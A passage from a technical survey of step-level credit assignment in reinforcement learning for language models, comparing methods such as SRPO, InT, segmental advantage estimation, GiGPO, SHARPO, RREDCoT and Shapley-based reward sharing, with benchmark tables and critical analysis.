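Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems, using about eight outputs per prompt for every method. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the models on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Self-located restarts scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. They describe random restarts as comparable to GRPO, and SPO's tree method also scored close to GRPO on many tasks. The table gives some of the scores in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

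| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random restarts | Self-located restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
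| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

With only three seeds and spreads this large, many of the differences are unreliable. Random restarts performed very differently from GRPO on individual tasks. On physics, they scored 13 points higher than GRPO with Qwen and 8 points lower with OLMo.

None of these methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, but its physics score rose by 19 points with self-located restarts. Samanta and colleagues interpret the gains on other subjects as generalization. But better credit for mathematical steps should help most with mathematics, so some of the gain may come from a more general change, such as how the model presents its answers.

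SRPO uses four ordinary and four restarted outputs, a split chosen after comparing it with eight endings from one restart point and with four endings from each of two restart points. The comparison used the same ten benchmarks as the final results, which therefore slightly favour SRPO.

The coding experiment trained and tested OLMo on the same 383 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Some of each problem's unit tests determined the reward, and the rest were used for evaluation. Self-located restarts reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts, and their final pass rate was higher. The experiment did not test whether these gains carry over to new problems.

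SRPO processed only 8% more tokens than GRPO in this experiment, but training took 1.5 times as long because the restarts had to wait until a solution had failed and the search for its error had finished. If the speed-up is measured in updates, the speed-up in training time is a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

Most restarts gave the model nothing to learn from because all four endings received the same score. This happened in 65% to 88% of restarted groups, depending on the update, compared with 31% to 66% of ordinary groups. But the success rate of restarted endings rose from 3.9% to 12.5% over 11 updates, so restarts became more useful during training.

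### Can a model find its own mistake?

To check the model's guesses in the coding experiment, Samanta and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to identify the step where each solution failed. About half of the guesses fell at or before the step Opus identified, so by that measure the retained text had no errors. In those cases, at least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the guess fell after that step.

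A guess can fall before the error without being accurate. Always naming the first thought would count as a success every time, but it would just restart the whole solution. Random guesses would also fall at or before the error about half the time if most errors were near the middle. Better evidence is that the success rate fell steadily as guesses moved further past the step Opus named. Differences in difficulty could partly explain this pattern, because errors on easier problems may be easier both to find and to fix.

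An earlier paper from the same group, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models without training them to find errors. When the models marked their own thoughts, 60% to 80% of restarts began from error-free text, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary reasoning. Three stronger models provided the reference location of the first error, but they named the same step in only 51% of cases, so the location is often debatable. In agent tasks, *My FAULT* (2026) uses an agent's diagnosis of its own failures to assign penalties. In 82 of 300 failures, the most heavily penalized step was exactly the one an independent judge chose.

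*Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing restart points, with the rest of the training kept the same. The first asks the model for its earliest error, and the second picks the tokens with the highest entropy. The third, the paper's own method, shows the model the result, has it write a short reflection, and measures how much this changes the probability of each token in the original output. It restarts where the probability changes most. The scores below are percentages for Qwen3-8B. ScienceWorld is a text game of elementary science tasks.

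| Task | GRPO | Model names the error | Highest entropy | Largest probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.2 | 53.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Code | 55.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.5 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 72.0 |

Asking the model to find the error was the weakest of the three methods on every task, and it beat GRPO only in the game. This weakens the case for SRPO's way of finding errors, but it isn't conclusive. The model in this experiment did not mark its own thoughts, 14 of every 16 outputs were restarts, and all 16 shared one average. Some restarts also came from successful outputs, where there was no error to find.

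The experiment does show that restarts can save compute. Chen and colleagues' method generated 35% to 61% fewer tokens than GRPO, because each restarted output reuses the beginning of an earlier one. However, the method depends on the model interpreting its feedback correctly. In 44% of cases, a version of the model with 1.7 billion parameters misreported whether its program had passed, and in ScienceWorld it did no better with this method than with GRPO.

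### Replacing the faulty step

Returning to the point before an error helps only if the model can sometimes write a better step there. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They sampled new endings from several starting points and counted the problems with at least one correct answer.

| Text before the new ending | Problems solved, out of 334 |
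|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Steps before the error | 31 |
| Steps before the error, and the error | 29 |
| Steps before the error, and a replacement written without a reference solution | 47 |
| Steps before the error, and a replacement written with a reference solution | 80 |

The paper's average success rates are too low to match these counts if each problem had the stated 32 endings, so the counts probably combine several failed outputs for each problem. Even so, removing the error alone made almost no difference, and starting over worked slightly better. These states may be improvable in the theorem's sense, since a better step exists, but the model almost never writes that step. SRPO's four new endings would nearly always fail on such problems.

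When the model succeeds only occasionally, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) keeps the beginning of a successful output, rather than a failed one, and has the model continue from there. In one example, the model had to find the surface area of a cube with three tunnels drilled through it. It solved the problem in two of eight attempts and forgot to correct for the tunnels' overlap in most attempts. When it continued from the point where a successful attempt noted that the tunnels cross, it solved the problem in four of eight, which gave it an even mix of successes and failures to learn from.

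InT (intervention training) is meant for problems with no successful output. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, usually written by a person, identifies the first wrong step, and writes a single replacement step. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that reveal the final answer and keep those from which at least one of 32 endings succeeds. They then train the model to imitate the steps before the error and the replacement step, and afterward run ordinary GRPO.

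Unlike SRPO, InT also trains on the beginning of the solution. Yang and colleagues reason that if the model later begins its solution differently, the replacement step may no longer apply. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the beginning and the replacement, but 162 when they left out the beginning. Adding the successful ending reduced the number to 111, which they attribute to less exploration.

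On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, the full method raised accuracy from 11.7% to 25.6%. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the replacement steps. The paper's overall averages, 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO alone, include the training problems. Without them, the averages on the four test sets are 34.9 and 32.0.

Results depend heavily on how the model uses the reference solutions. When Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate whole reference solutions before GRPO, it averaged 21.2 on the four test sets, compared with 25.1 for the untrained model. They suggest that imitating text the model would rarely write disrupts its existing way of reasoning. InT leaves most of the model's own text unchanged, because a replacement step is usually shorter than 200 tokens in a solution of nearly 7,000.

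## Estimating credit when resampling is too costly or impossible

Sampling continuations works best on short mathematical solutions and takes a great deal of compute on long reasoning. Ielanskyi and colleagues sampled continuations for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with up to 40 segments per solution, which took 100 GPU-hours. A training run would have to repeat this at every update. They also tried limiting the length of the continuations, but this cut off many before they reached an answer, including some that would have been correct, so the estimated values were too low.

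Resampling can be even harder with agents. Zhang cites a software engineering setup in which the average run took 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Even if a developer has enough compute for continuations of that length, the agent may have made changes outside the text that no program can undo, which would prevent resampling from the same state.

### The same text in two different worlds

Suppose an agent has to book a train. The booking site shows one seat left on the 9:40, and the agent tries to buy it. Four times out of five, the seat is still free and the task succeeds. Otherwise, another customer has just taken it and the task fails. The text before the purchase is identical either way, but the *hidden state* differs, meaning anything that affects the outcome but does not appear in the text.

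The value before the purchase is 0.8, so the purchase receives a credit of +0.2 when the seat is free and −0.8 when it is gone. These credits average to zero over many runs. If the agent chooses its actions based only on the recorded text, hidden state makes credit noisier but does not bias it.

Sampling several continuations from the same step requires restoring the environment each time. If a program started nine continuations on the live site while the seat was free, the first would buy it and the other eight would fail, giving an estimated value of 0.11 instead of 0.8. Feeding the same text back to the model would not make the seat available again. A simulated site could be reset, and files in a container can be restored, but nobody can restore a live web page or ask a human user the same question nine times as if for the first time. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 19 are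 meant to handle limited replay and 10 are meant to handle hidden state.

Hidden state is a bigger problem when it influenced the agent's choice, for example when the agent saw a screenshot that wasn't logged. Zhang shows that the recorded text, action and outcome may then not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or harmed.

### Critics that rely on fewer forecasts

A critic can estimate credit without restarting generation from intermediate steps. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic was poor at comparing possible next steps, so several newer methods use a critic's forecasts more sparingly.

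Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, keep PPO's critic but change how its forecasts combine. Ordinary PPO discounts later changes in the forecast by a factor of $\lambda$ for every token in between. Their method, SAE, applies the factor only where a new segment begins:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\, \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if a segment begins at token } t+1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

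A segment begins at every token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a boundary every 20 tokens, a token is credited with 86% of a change in the critic's forecast 60 tokens later, compared with 5% under ordinary PPO. The critic still makes a forecast at every token, which serves as the baseline for that token's credit, but only the forecasts at boundaries are used to estimate future reward.

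Gong and colleagues support this with a bound on the bias. They assume segments of equal length $M$ in an output of $T$ tokens, and a critic whose error at token $t$ is at most $\alpha e^{(T-t)/\beta}$. The bias at the first token is then at most

$$\alpha\, e^{T/\beta}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\right]$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the critic's error at the first token, which segments do not affect. The fraction is below 1 even for one-token segments, so making them longer can at most halve the bound. Setting $\lambda = 1$ also removes the fraction but adds noise. The assumption about errors is also questionable, because it allows them to be largest at the start of an output, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues measured errors that grew toward the end.

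The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The scores are percentages.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 | 27.5 | 74.1 | 15.3 | 38.1 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 34.8 | 29.2 | 74.9 | 16.3 | 38.8 |
| PPO, $\lambda$ set by output length | 35.4 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 16.3 | 38.9 |
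| SAE | 38.5 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 17.6 | 41.0 |

The GRPO scores come from update 400, after which its training became unstable, and the others come from update 600. SAE also beat GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ on models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science questions. With the smallest model, SAE beat the baselines at every probability threshold tested, from 0.05 to 0.9. However, segments of equal length did not make training more sample-efficient in a preliminary test. This result fits poorly with the theorem, which covers only equal lengths, and suggests that where the boundaries fall matters more with a critic than with sampled continuations.

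Gong and colleagues checked SAE's credit against sampled values. They picked spans at random, sampled 32 continuations from the start and end of each, and used the difference between the two estimated values as the true advantage of every token in the span. SAE's credit correlated with this reference better than ordinary PPO's did at any $\lambda$ they tried. The reference is the same for all tokens in a span, which may favour a method that smooths credit over many tokens. Still, the thresholds with higher correlations also tended to produce more accurate models.

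### One segment ahead

Kumar and colleagues go further and use the critic to make forecasts only where a tool call changes the context. Their method, CARL (here short for Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning), divides an output with $K$ tool calls into $2K+1$ segments. For each call, the model writes the query in one segment and extracts the useful part of the reply in another. The program replaces the raw reply with this extract before the model continues. The last segment contains the answer.

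Each segment's credit is the change in the critic's forecast across that segment alone, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.30, rises to 0.80 after a good search, and falls to 0.35 when the model extracts the wrong name from the page. The final answer is wrong.

| Segment | Credit from one segment ahead | Credit from the final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.50 | −0.30 |
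| Extraction | −0.45 | −0.80 |
| Answer | −0.35 | −0.35 |

Looking one segment ahead avoids penalizing the good search for the bad extraction. Using the final outcome instead lowered accuracy by about seven points in the comparison of $\lambda$ settings described earlier.

Nothing later in the output corrects a bad prediction by the critic, so the critic needs careful training beforehand. Kumar and colleagues first train it to predict the final reward at every boundary, using questions that the model can answer from memory and questions that it can't. The model attempts each question both with and without tools. After this warm-up, the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates was 0.043, compared with 0.137 after a warm-up on random data and 0.238 with no warm-up. Skipping the warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require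 facts from two articles, by about nine points.

The main baseline was Search-R1, an earlier method that trains models to search using one outcome reward. On three sets of questions that need several searches, CARL's average accuracy was higher than that of the best Search-R1 version, by 9.6 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 6.7 points for models with 7 billion. On questions that the larger model could answer from memory, CARL used tools 53% less often than Search-R1 with PPO and was 9.8 points more accurate. The two methods also have different tool interfaces, so the comparison of $\lambda$ settings is stronger evidence for segment credit.

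Kumar and colleagues tested the critic's forecasts before the first segment. When given one question that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer unaided and one that it could not, the critic ranked the answerable one higher 93% of the time. It had therefore learned which questions were hard for the model, but the PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested had probably learned that too and still ranked next steps poorly. Comparing the critic's forecasts with continuations sampled before and after each search would test the credit more directly, and would be feasible because the tools were Python and a fixed search index.

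A second method named CARL, short for Criticality-Aware Agentic Reinforcement Learning (*CARL*, 2025), branches at states where the agent's entropy is high and updates only the actions taken there. It builds a tree of runs, so it must resume from intermediate states and is closer to the sampling methods of the earlier sections. On one of its measures, it scored 58.4, compared with 56.2 when it branched at random and 57.5 when it updated all actions.

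### Turns as segments

For most agents, each reply from the environment marks a natural boundary between steps. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains a critic to forecast the return at each of these boundaries from text that includes the environment's reply, so PPO's advantage formula has one term per turn instead of one per token. In a run of 28 turns, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the first turn's advantage includes 25% of any change in the critic's forecast at the last turn. ArCHer, an earlier method, also combined a turn-level critic with token-level updates.

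The critic doesn't require a restart, but it assumes that the text is enough to forecast the outcome well. In the train example, even a perfect critic can only forecast 0.8 before the purchase, because the text is the same whether or not the seat is free. Long turns are also a problem, because every token in a turn gets the same credit. If an agent reasons correctly for 500 tokens and then mistypes a file name in the command, the correct reasoning is penalized along with the mistake.

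### Other runs that passed through the same state

Agents working on the same task often end up in the same place. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this to compare actions without a critic or any extra runs. The method, GiGPO, samples a group of runs as in GRPO and looks for states that occur more than once. *STAPO* (2026), which builds on it, defines the group for a repeated state $\tilde s$ as

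$$G(\tilde s) = \{(a_t^{(i)}, R_t^{(i)}) : s_t^{(i)} = \tilde s\}$$

where $a_t^{(i)}$ is what run $i$ did at that point and $R_t^{(i)}$ is the reward it collected from then on. An action's step-level advantage $A^S$ compares its reward with others in the group. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole run, $A^E$, in a formula given by *State2State* (2026):

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

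The weight $\omega$ sets how much the local comparison counts.

Suppose the task in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. Four of eight runs reach the sink with a dirty mug. Three wash it and succeed, while the fourth walks away and fails. Their average reward is 0.75, so washing gets +0.25 and walking away gets −0.75 (before any division by the standard deviation). The four runs serve as four continuations from the same state, without extra sampling. But the credit for most actions is based on only one or a few outcomes, so a good action still gets blamed if the agent later drops the mug.

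In the ALFWorld experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. At iteration 10, over 20% of the groups had at least ten members. Each task had eight runs, so some runs must have returned to the same state, which fits the paper's explanation that the untrained agent often hit dead ends and tried invalid actions. By the end, the success rate was above 80% and most groups had six to eight members, because the runs had become similar. When every run takes the same action, the comparison gives no information about the alternatives.

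Grouping by repeated states has a more serious weakness, described in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026). Two states can look identical but differ in what remains to be done. Suppose several agents stand in front of the same closed fridge. Those that have already washed the mug walk on to the coffee machine and succeed 90% of the time. Those still looking for a mug correctly open the fridge, but succeed only 40% of the time. If GiGPO groups all these agents together because they face the same fridge, it will penalize opening the fridge. More runs won't fix this error, because the agents' choices depend on progress that isn't part of the grouping rule.

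Including the history in the definition of a state solves this problem, but the more history two runs have to share, the smaller the groups get, until most states occur only once and there is nothing to compare. To address this, HGPO forms groups at several depths of history and combines them. Free-text observations such as web pages are also hard to group, because their wording rarely repeats exactly. *STAPO* groups them by similarity, which can merge states that differ in an important detail.

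GiGPO's group sizes and success rates show that repeated states are common enough to use, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the credit is. Testing its accuracy would require sampling continuations from the grouped states, which is possible in a simulator like ALFWorld.

### Learning from a successful run

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, also use other runs in the group but do not require them to share a state. They take one successful run and insert its text into the model's prompt. Then they measure whether this makes each segment of a failed run more or less likely. The model with the extra text is the "teacher" and the model without it is the "student". For a segment $z_k$ with $m_k$ tokens and a successful run $h$, the gap between them is

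$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{m_k}\left[\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_k \mid b_{k-1}, h) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(z_k \mid b_{k-1})\right]$$

No text is generated, because both probabilities come from running the model over tokens that already exist. SHARPO turns the gap into a weight near 1 and uses it to scale the GRPO advantage $A$:

$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\Delta_k}},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right), \qquad A_k = \left[1 + \mu(\rho_k w_k - 1)\right] A$$

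The factor $\rho_k$ is the average segment length divided by the segment's own length, limited to between 0.25 and 4. The mixing weight $\mu$ controls how far the result departs from ordinary GRPO. In a failed run, a segment to which the teacher assigns a higher probability gets a smaller penalty.

The justification is Bayes' rule. If $V$ is the chance of success before a segment and $Q$ the chance after it, then

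$$\frac{P(z_k \mid b_{k-1}, \text{success})}{P(z_k \mid b_{k-1})} = \frac{Q}{V}$$

A segment that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 is therefore twice as common among successful runs as among all runs. If the teacher matched the full distribution of successful runs, the gap would always be positive for helpful segments and negative for harmful ones. Du and colleagues prove their result for this ideal teacher. The actual teacher is given only one successful run, so it may well assign low probability to a different but equally good route.

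They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives percentage success rates on 128 held-out tasks, with standard deviations over three runs. StepOPSD is a related method that weights tokens separately. The table shows its better setting for each benchmark.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 1.2 |
| StepOPSD | 78.1 ± 3.4 | 69.3 ± 1.6 |
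| SHARPO, $\mu = 0.2$ | 84.4 ± 2.8 | 75.3 ± 1.2 |
| SHARPO, $\mu = 0.05$ | 84.9 ± 1.2 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |

These are large gains for such a small change in credit. At $\mu = 0.05$, the teacher can change the credit of an average-length segment by at most 1%. Even with the most extreme length factors, the multiplier stays between 0.96 and 1.19. Raising $\mu$ to 0.2 quadruples the adjustments but barely changes the results. Tiny corrections may add up over 200 updates, but the length factor, which shifts weight from long passages of reasoning to short actions, is at least as plausible an explanation. A run with the length factor alone would help separate the two explanations. Du and colleagues did not compare the gaps with sampled values.

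SHARPO also never changes the sign of the GRPO advantage, so it still penalizes a helpful action in a failed run, though slightly less. If every run in a group fails, there is no successful run to give the teacher as input.

### Redistributing the reward

If the training data include the correct answer, a program can measure how much each segment raises the probability of that answer. The idea goes back to RUDDER, a 2019 algorithm that trains a separate network to predict the final reward from the record so far. The contribution of step $t$ is the change in that prediction:

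$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

This looks like a segment advantage computed with a critic, but RUDDER gives the contributions as new rewards during the run, so the learner gets feedback before the end. The total reward of the run stays the same.

Ielanskyi and colleagues adapt this to language models in RREDCoT. Instead of training a separate predictor, they use the model itself. At each boundary, the program appends the reference answer $y^*$ and measures its probability, then does the same with a complete reference solution $u^*$. The unnormalized share of segment $k$ is

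$$\left[p(y^* \mid b_k) - p(y^* \mid b_{k-1})\right] + \left[p(u^* \mid b_k) - p(u^* \mid b_{k-1})\right]$$

The first bracket measures how much the segment improved the model's chance of answering correctly if it stopped reasoning there. The second is a proxy for the value of continuing to reason. The method then scales the shares to add to 1 and multiplies each by the output's GRPO advantage.

In the baker's problem, suppose these changes equal the changes in value, which are +0.05, −0.70, −0.05 and −0.05. Dividing them by their sum of −0.75 gives shares of −0.07, 0.93, 0.07 and 0.07. Multiplying these shares by the GRPO advantage of −1.73 gives the correct first line a credit of +0.12 and the subtraction error −1.61. In their main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues instead divide by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Taken literally, this would give the error a share of −0.82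 and therefore a credit of +1.42, unless the code corrects the sign elsewhere.

Instead of sampling continuations, RREDCoT relies on the assumption that the reference solution represents all good solutions. A model could solve the baker's problem by noting that 50 rolls fill four trays with two rolls left over. This would make the reference solution's "6 × 12 = 72" less likely as the next line, so the estimate would drop even though the model was on track. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they consider this rare in mathematics. The method is also hard to apply to problems without an informative reference solution.

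The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with outputs of up to 25,000 tokens. RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME (90.8% vs. 85.0%) and the 2026 AIME (47.5% vs. 44.2%), but slightly lower on the 2025 AIME (58.3% vs. 60.0%). Each exam has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so the differences are 14, 8 and 4 attempts out of 240. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and its run seems to have used the probability of the correct answer as its reward, while GRPO's reward came from checking the answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that redistribution itself improves accuracy.

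Ielanskyi and colleagues found a relatively high correlation between RREDCoT's credit and credit estimated from sampled continuations, especially late in the output. They also tested measures of how strongly the output depends on each segment, such as deleting the segment and seeing what changes. These measures, which don't use the correct answer, correlated with one another but captured something different from credit.

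### Information gain

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) needs only the correct answer, not a full solution. After each step, it measures the average log-probability per token of the correct answer $y^*$, as if the model had to answer immediately:

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid b_k)$$

A step's gain is the amount by which it exceeds the highest level so far, which the paper calls a watermark:

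$$g_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = \max(h_{k-1},\ \ell_k), \qquad h_0 = \ell_0$$

The watermark prevents a model from repeatedly lowering and then raising the answer's probability to collect more reward. When an answer can be written in several forms, such as 1.6 and 8/5, the method uses the most probable one.

In the failed solution to the baker's problem, $\ell$ might start at −2.0, rise to −1.2 after the correct first line, and fall to −3.5 after the subtraction error. The first line gains 0.8, but the error gains 0 because no step can have a negative gain. The signal therefore never penalizes a mistake directly. It can also miss useful preparation. A line that defines the right variables may greatly improve the model's chance of eventually solving the problem without making the answer more likely at that moment.

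The method then discards the distinction between steps. It adds up the gains and, after normalizing the sums within the group, gives all reasoning tokens of an output the same advantage. Because of the watermark, the sum simplifies to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \max_{0 \le k \le K} \ell_k - \ell_0$$

The result depends only on the highest probability the correct answer reached at any point in the output. This is a more informative score for the whole output than 0 or 1, but it does not assign credit to individual segments, even though it is calculated step by step.

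With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method scored 73.0% on the English part of TAL-SCQ5K, a set of exam questions, compared with 62.0% for GRPO and 64.0% before training. On the 2025 AIME it scored 13.3%, or 4 problems out of 30. But the training also included a term that makes the model imitate its own correct outputs. Without that term, the AIME score fell to zero, and the MATH score fell only from 61.4% to 60.8%.

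To validate $\ell_k$, the paper compares it with the success rate of 32 continuations from each of 225 points in solutions to 84 GSM8K problems. The rank correlation was 0.623 (1 would mean identical rankings). The comparison mixes points from different problems, so some of the agreement may reflect only that easy problems have high values and likely answers throughout. It also tests the values themselves, while credit depends on the changes between them. For whole outputs, the watermark's summed gains had a correlation of 0.671 with sampled values, almost the same as the 0.670 for the last $\ell$ minus the first.

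### Shapley values

Some rewards can score incomplete text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use this to divide a reward with a formula from game theory. The Shapley value was designed to share a payoff among players who cooperate. In SCAR, the players are segments and the payoff is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. If $v(S)$ is the score of the text with only the segments in $S$ present, segment $i$ of $N$ receives

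$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the average increase in the score from adding the segment, over all orders in which the segments could arrive.

Suppose a film review consists of "The plot was slow" and "but the acting was superb", and the reward is higher for positive reviews. The first part scores −2 alone, the second scores 3 alone, and together they score 2. The first part changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1.5. The second part's Shapley value is 3.5. The two values add up to 2, the score of the full review.

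An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of segments, which is 256 scores for 8 segments and over a million for 20. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of scores with Owen values, which arrange the segments in nested groups and treat each outside group as a single block. The number then grows with the square of the number of segments. For longer texts, they also use phrases or sentences as segments.

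They tested SCAR with PPO on three tasks, and report the average reward over five random seeds. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Policy model | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

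A language model judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 56.3%. The extra scoring is worth the compute if the segments are long enough. On summaries, SCAR with phrases achieved more reward per GPU-hour than the baselines. With single tokens, it achieved less than a method that uses less compute and divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights.

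SCAR replaces missing segments with blanks, so the calculation assumes that the reward model can sensibly judge text with gaps. Cao and colleagues write that it would be better to have a language model rewrite the missing parts and average the scores, but this would bring back the extra computation of sampling. They did not compare SCAR's credit estimates with those from sampled continuations.

Unlike segment advantages, Shapley values measure how much the finished text's score depends on a segment, not how the segment changed what the model was likely to write next. An opening sentence that leads the model to a good argument may get no credit if the argument scores just as well without it. SCAR also assigns each segment's share of the reward when the segment ends, although the share depends on text written later. If a closing line makes an earlier joke work, part of the benefit goes to the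 joke. PPO counts only rewards that arrive after a token, so it does not count that part toward the closing line. Cao and colleagues prove that the best possible policy is unchanged because the total reward is unchanged, but individual updates can still be biased.

SCAR does not suit rewards that check only a final answer, as the paper acknowledges. In a correct solution to the baker's problem, a subset of lines would score 1 if it included "Answer: 11" and 0 otherwise. The answer line would therefore get all the credit, and the three lines of arithmetic that produced it would get none.

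## Compared with grading the steps themselves

The methods so far start from the final score and work out how much each segment contributed to it. In process supervision, a grader instead judges whether each step is good. For a plain error, this judgment usually matches the step's effect on the chance of success, but the two can differ in at least three situations. The table shows an example of each for the baker's problem, with invented values.

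| Step | Grader's verdict | Value before | Value after | Segment advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Makes a slip that this model usually catches | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Starts a valid but long algebraic solution | Correct | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.35 |

Restating the question is correct but useless, so it earns a good grade and no segment credit.

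The slip lowers the value only a little because this model tends to check its subtraction. In the earlier example, the same slip cut the value from 0.80 to 0.10 because that model rarely fixed it. A grader marks the line wrong in both cases. When this model fixes the slip, the value might rise from 0.75 to 0.95. The line with the fix then gets a credit of +0.20, while a grader marks it correct like any other sound line.

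Like the long calculation in the geometry problem, the algebra is a sound approach that the current model often fails to finish. A grade depends only on the text, while a segment advantage also depends on the model that continues it.

This makes segment credit a more direct way to raise the current model's success rate. Grading works better on problems the model never solves. Every value there is zero, so every segment advantage is zero, but a grader can still score sound steps higher than faulty ones.

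### From human labels to sampled ones

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for math word problems. A year later, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of model-written solutions as part of training a process reward model to predict those labels. The labels make up PRM800K, the dataset mentioned in the section on where to cut. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over training on final answers at about 8% when the reward model is used to judge finished solutions, rather than to train the model that writes them.

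Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced them with sampled continuations. It labels each step with the success rate of continuations from that point, which is an estimate of value and has the sampling noise described earlier. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains directly on such success rates, whereas human labels are 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, then labels each step by the relative change in that prediction, which is even closer to segment credit.

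A process reward model trained on sampled labels is effectively a critic. *Math-Shepherd* still differs from segment credit mainly because it rewards a step with the value after it, not with the change in value. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, explain why this matters when a program chooses which partial solutions to continue. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 scores higher than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, because the score includes what the earlier text achieved.

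In training, raw values can also reward padding. If the value is 0.80 and the model restates the problem three times, each restatement adds another 0.80 to the total reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that using values as rewards can lead training to the wrong policy. In the decision process they constructed, the policy that collects the most value falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

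They also proved that rewarding advantages doesn't change the best policy, no matter which model the values come from. For text, this follows from the telescoping sum in the section on decision processes, because all outputs for the same prompt have the same starting value.

### Measuring progress with another model

Setlur and colleagues call the change in value "progress" and measure it with a second model, the prover. The credit for segment $z_k$ is

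$$Q^{\pi}(b_{k-1}, z_k) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(b_{k-1}, z_k)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's opinion. The first term is the expected outcome reward if the model in training continues after the segment. The second is the change in the prover's success rate across the segment.

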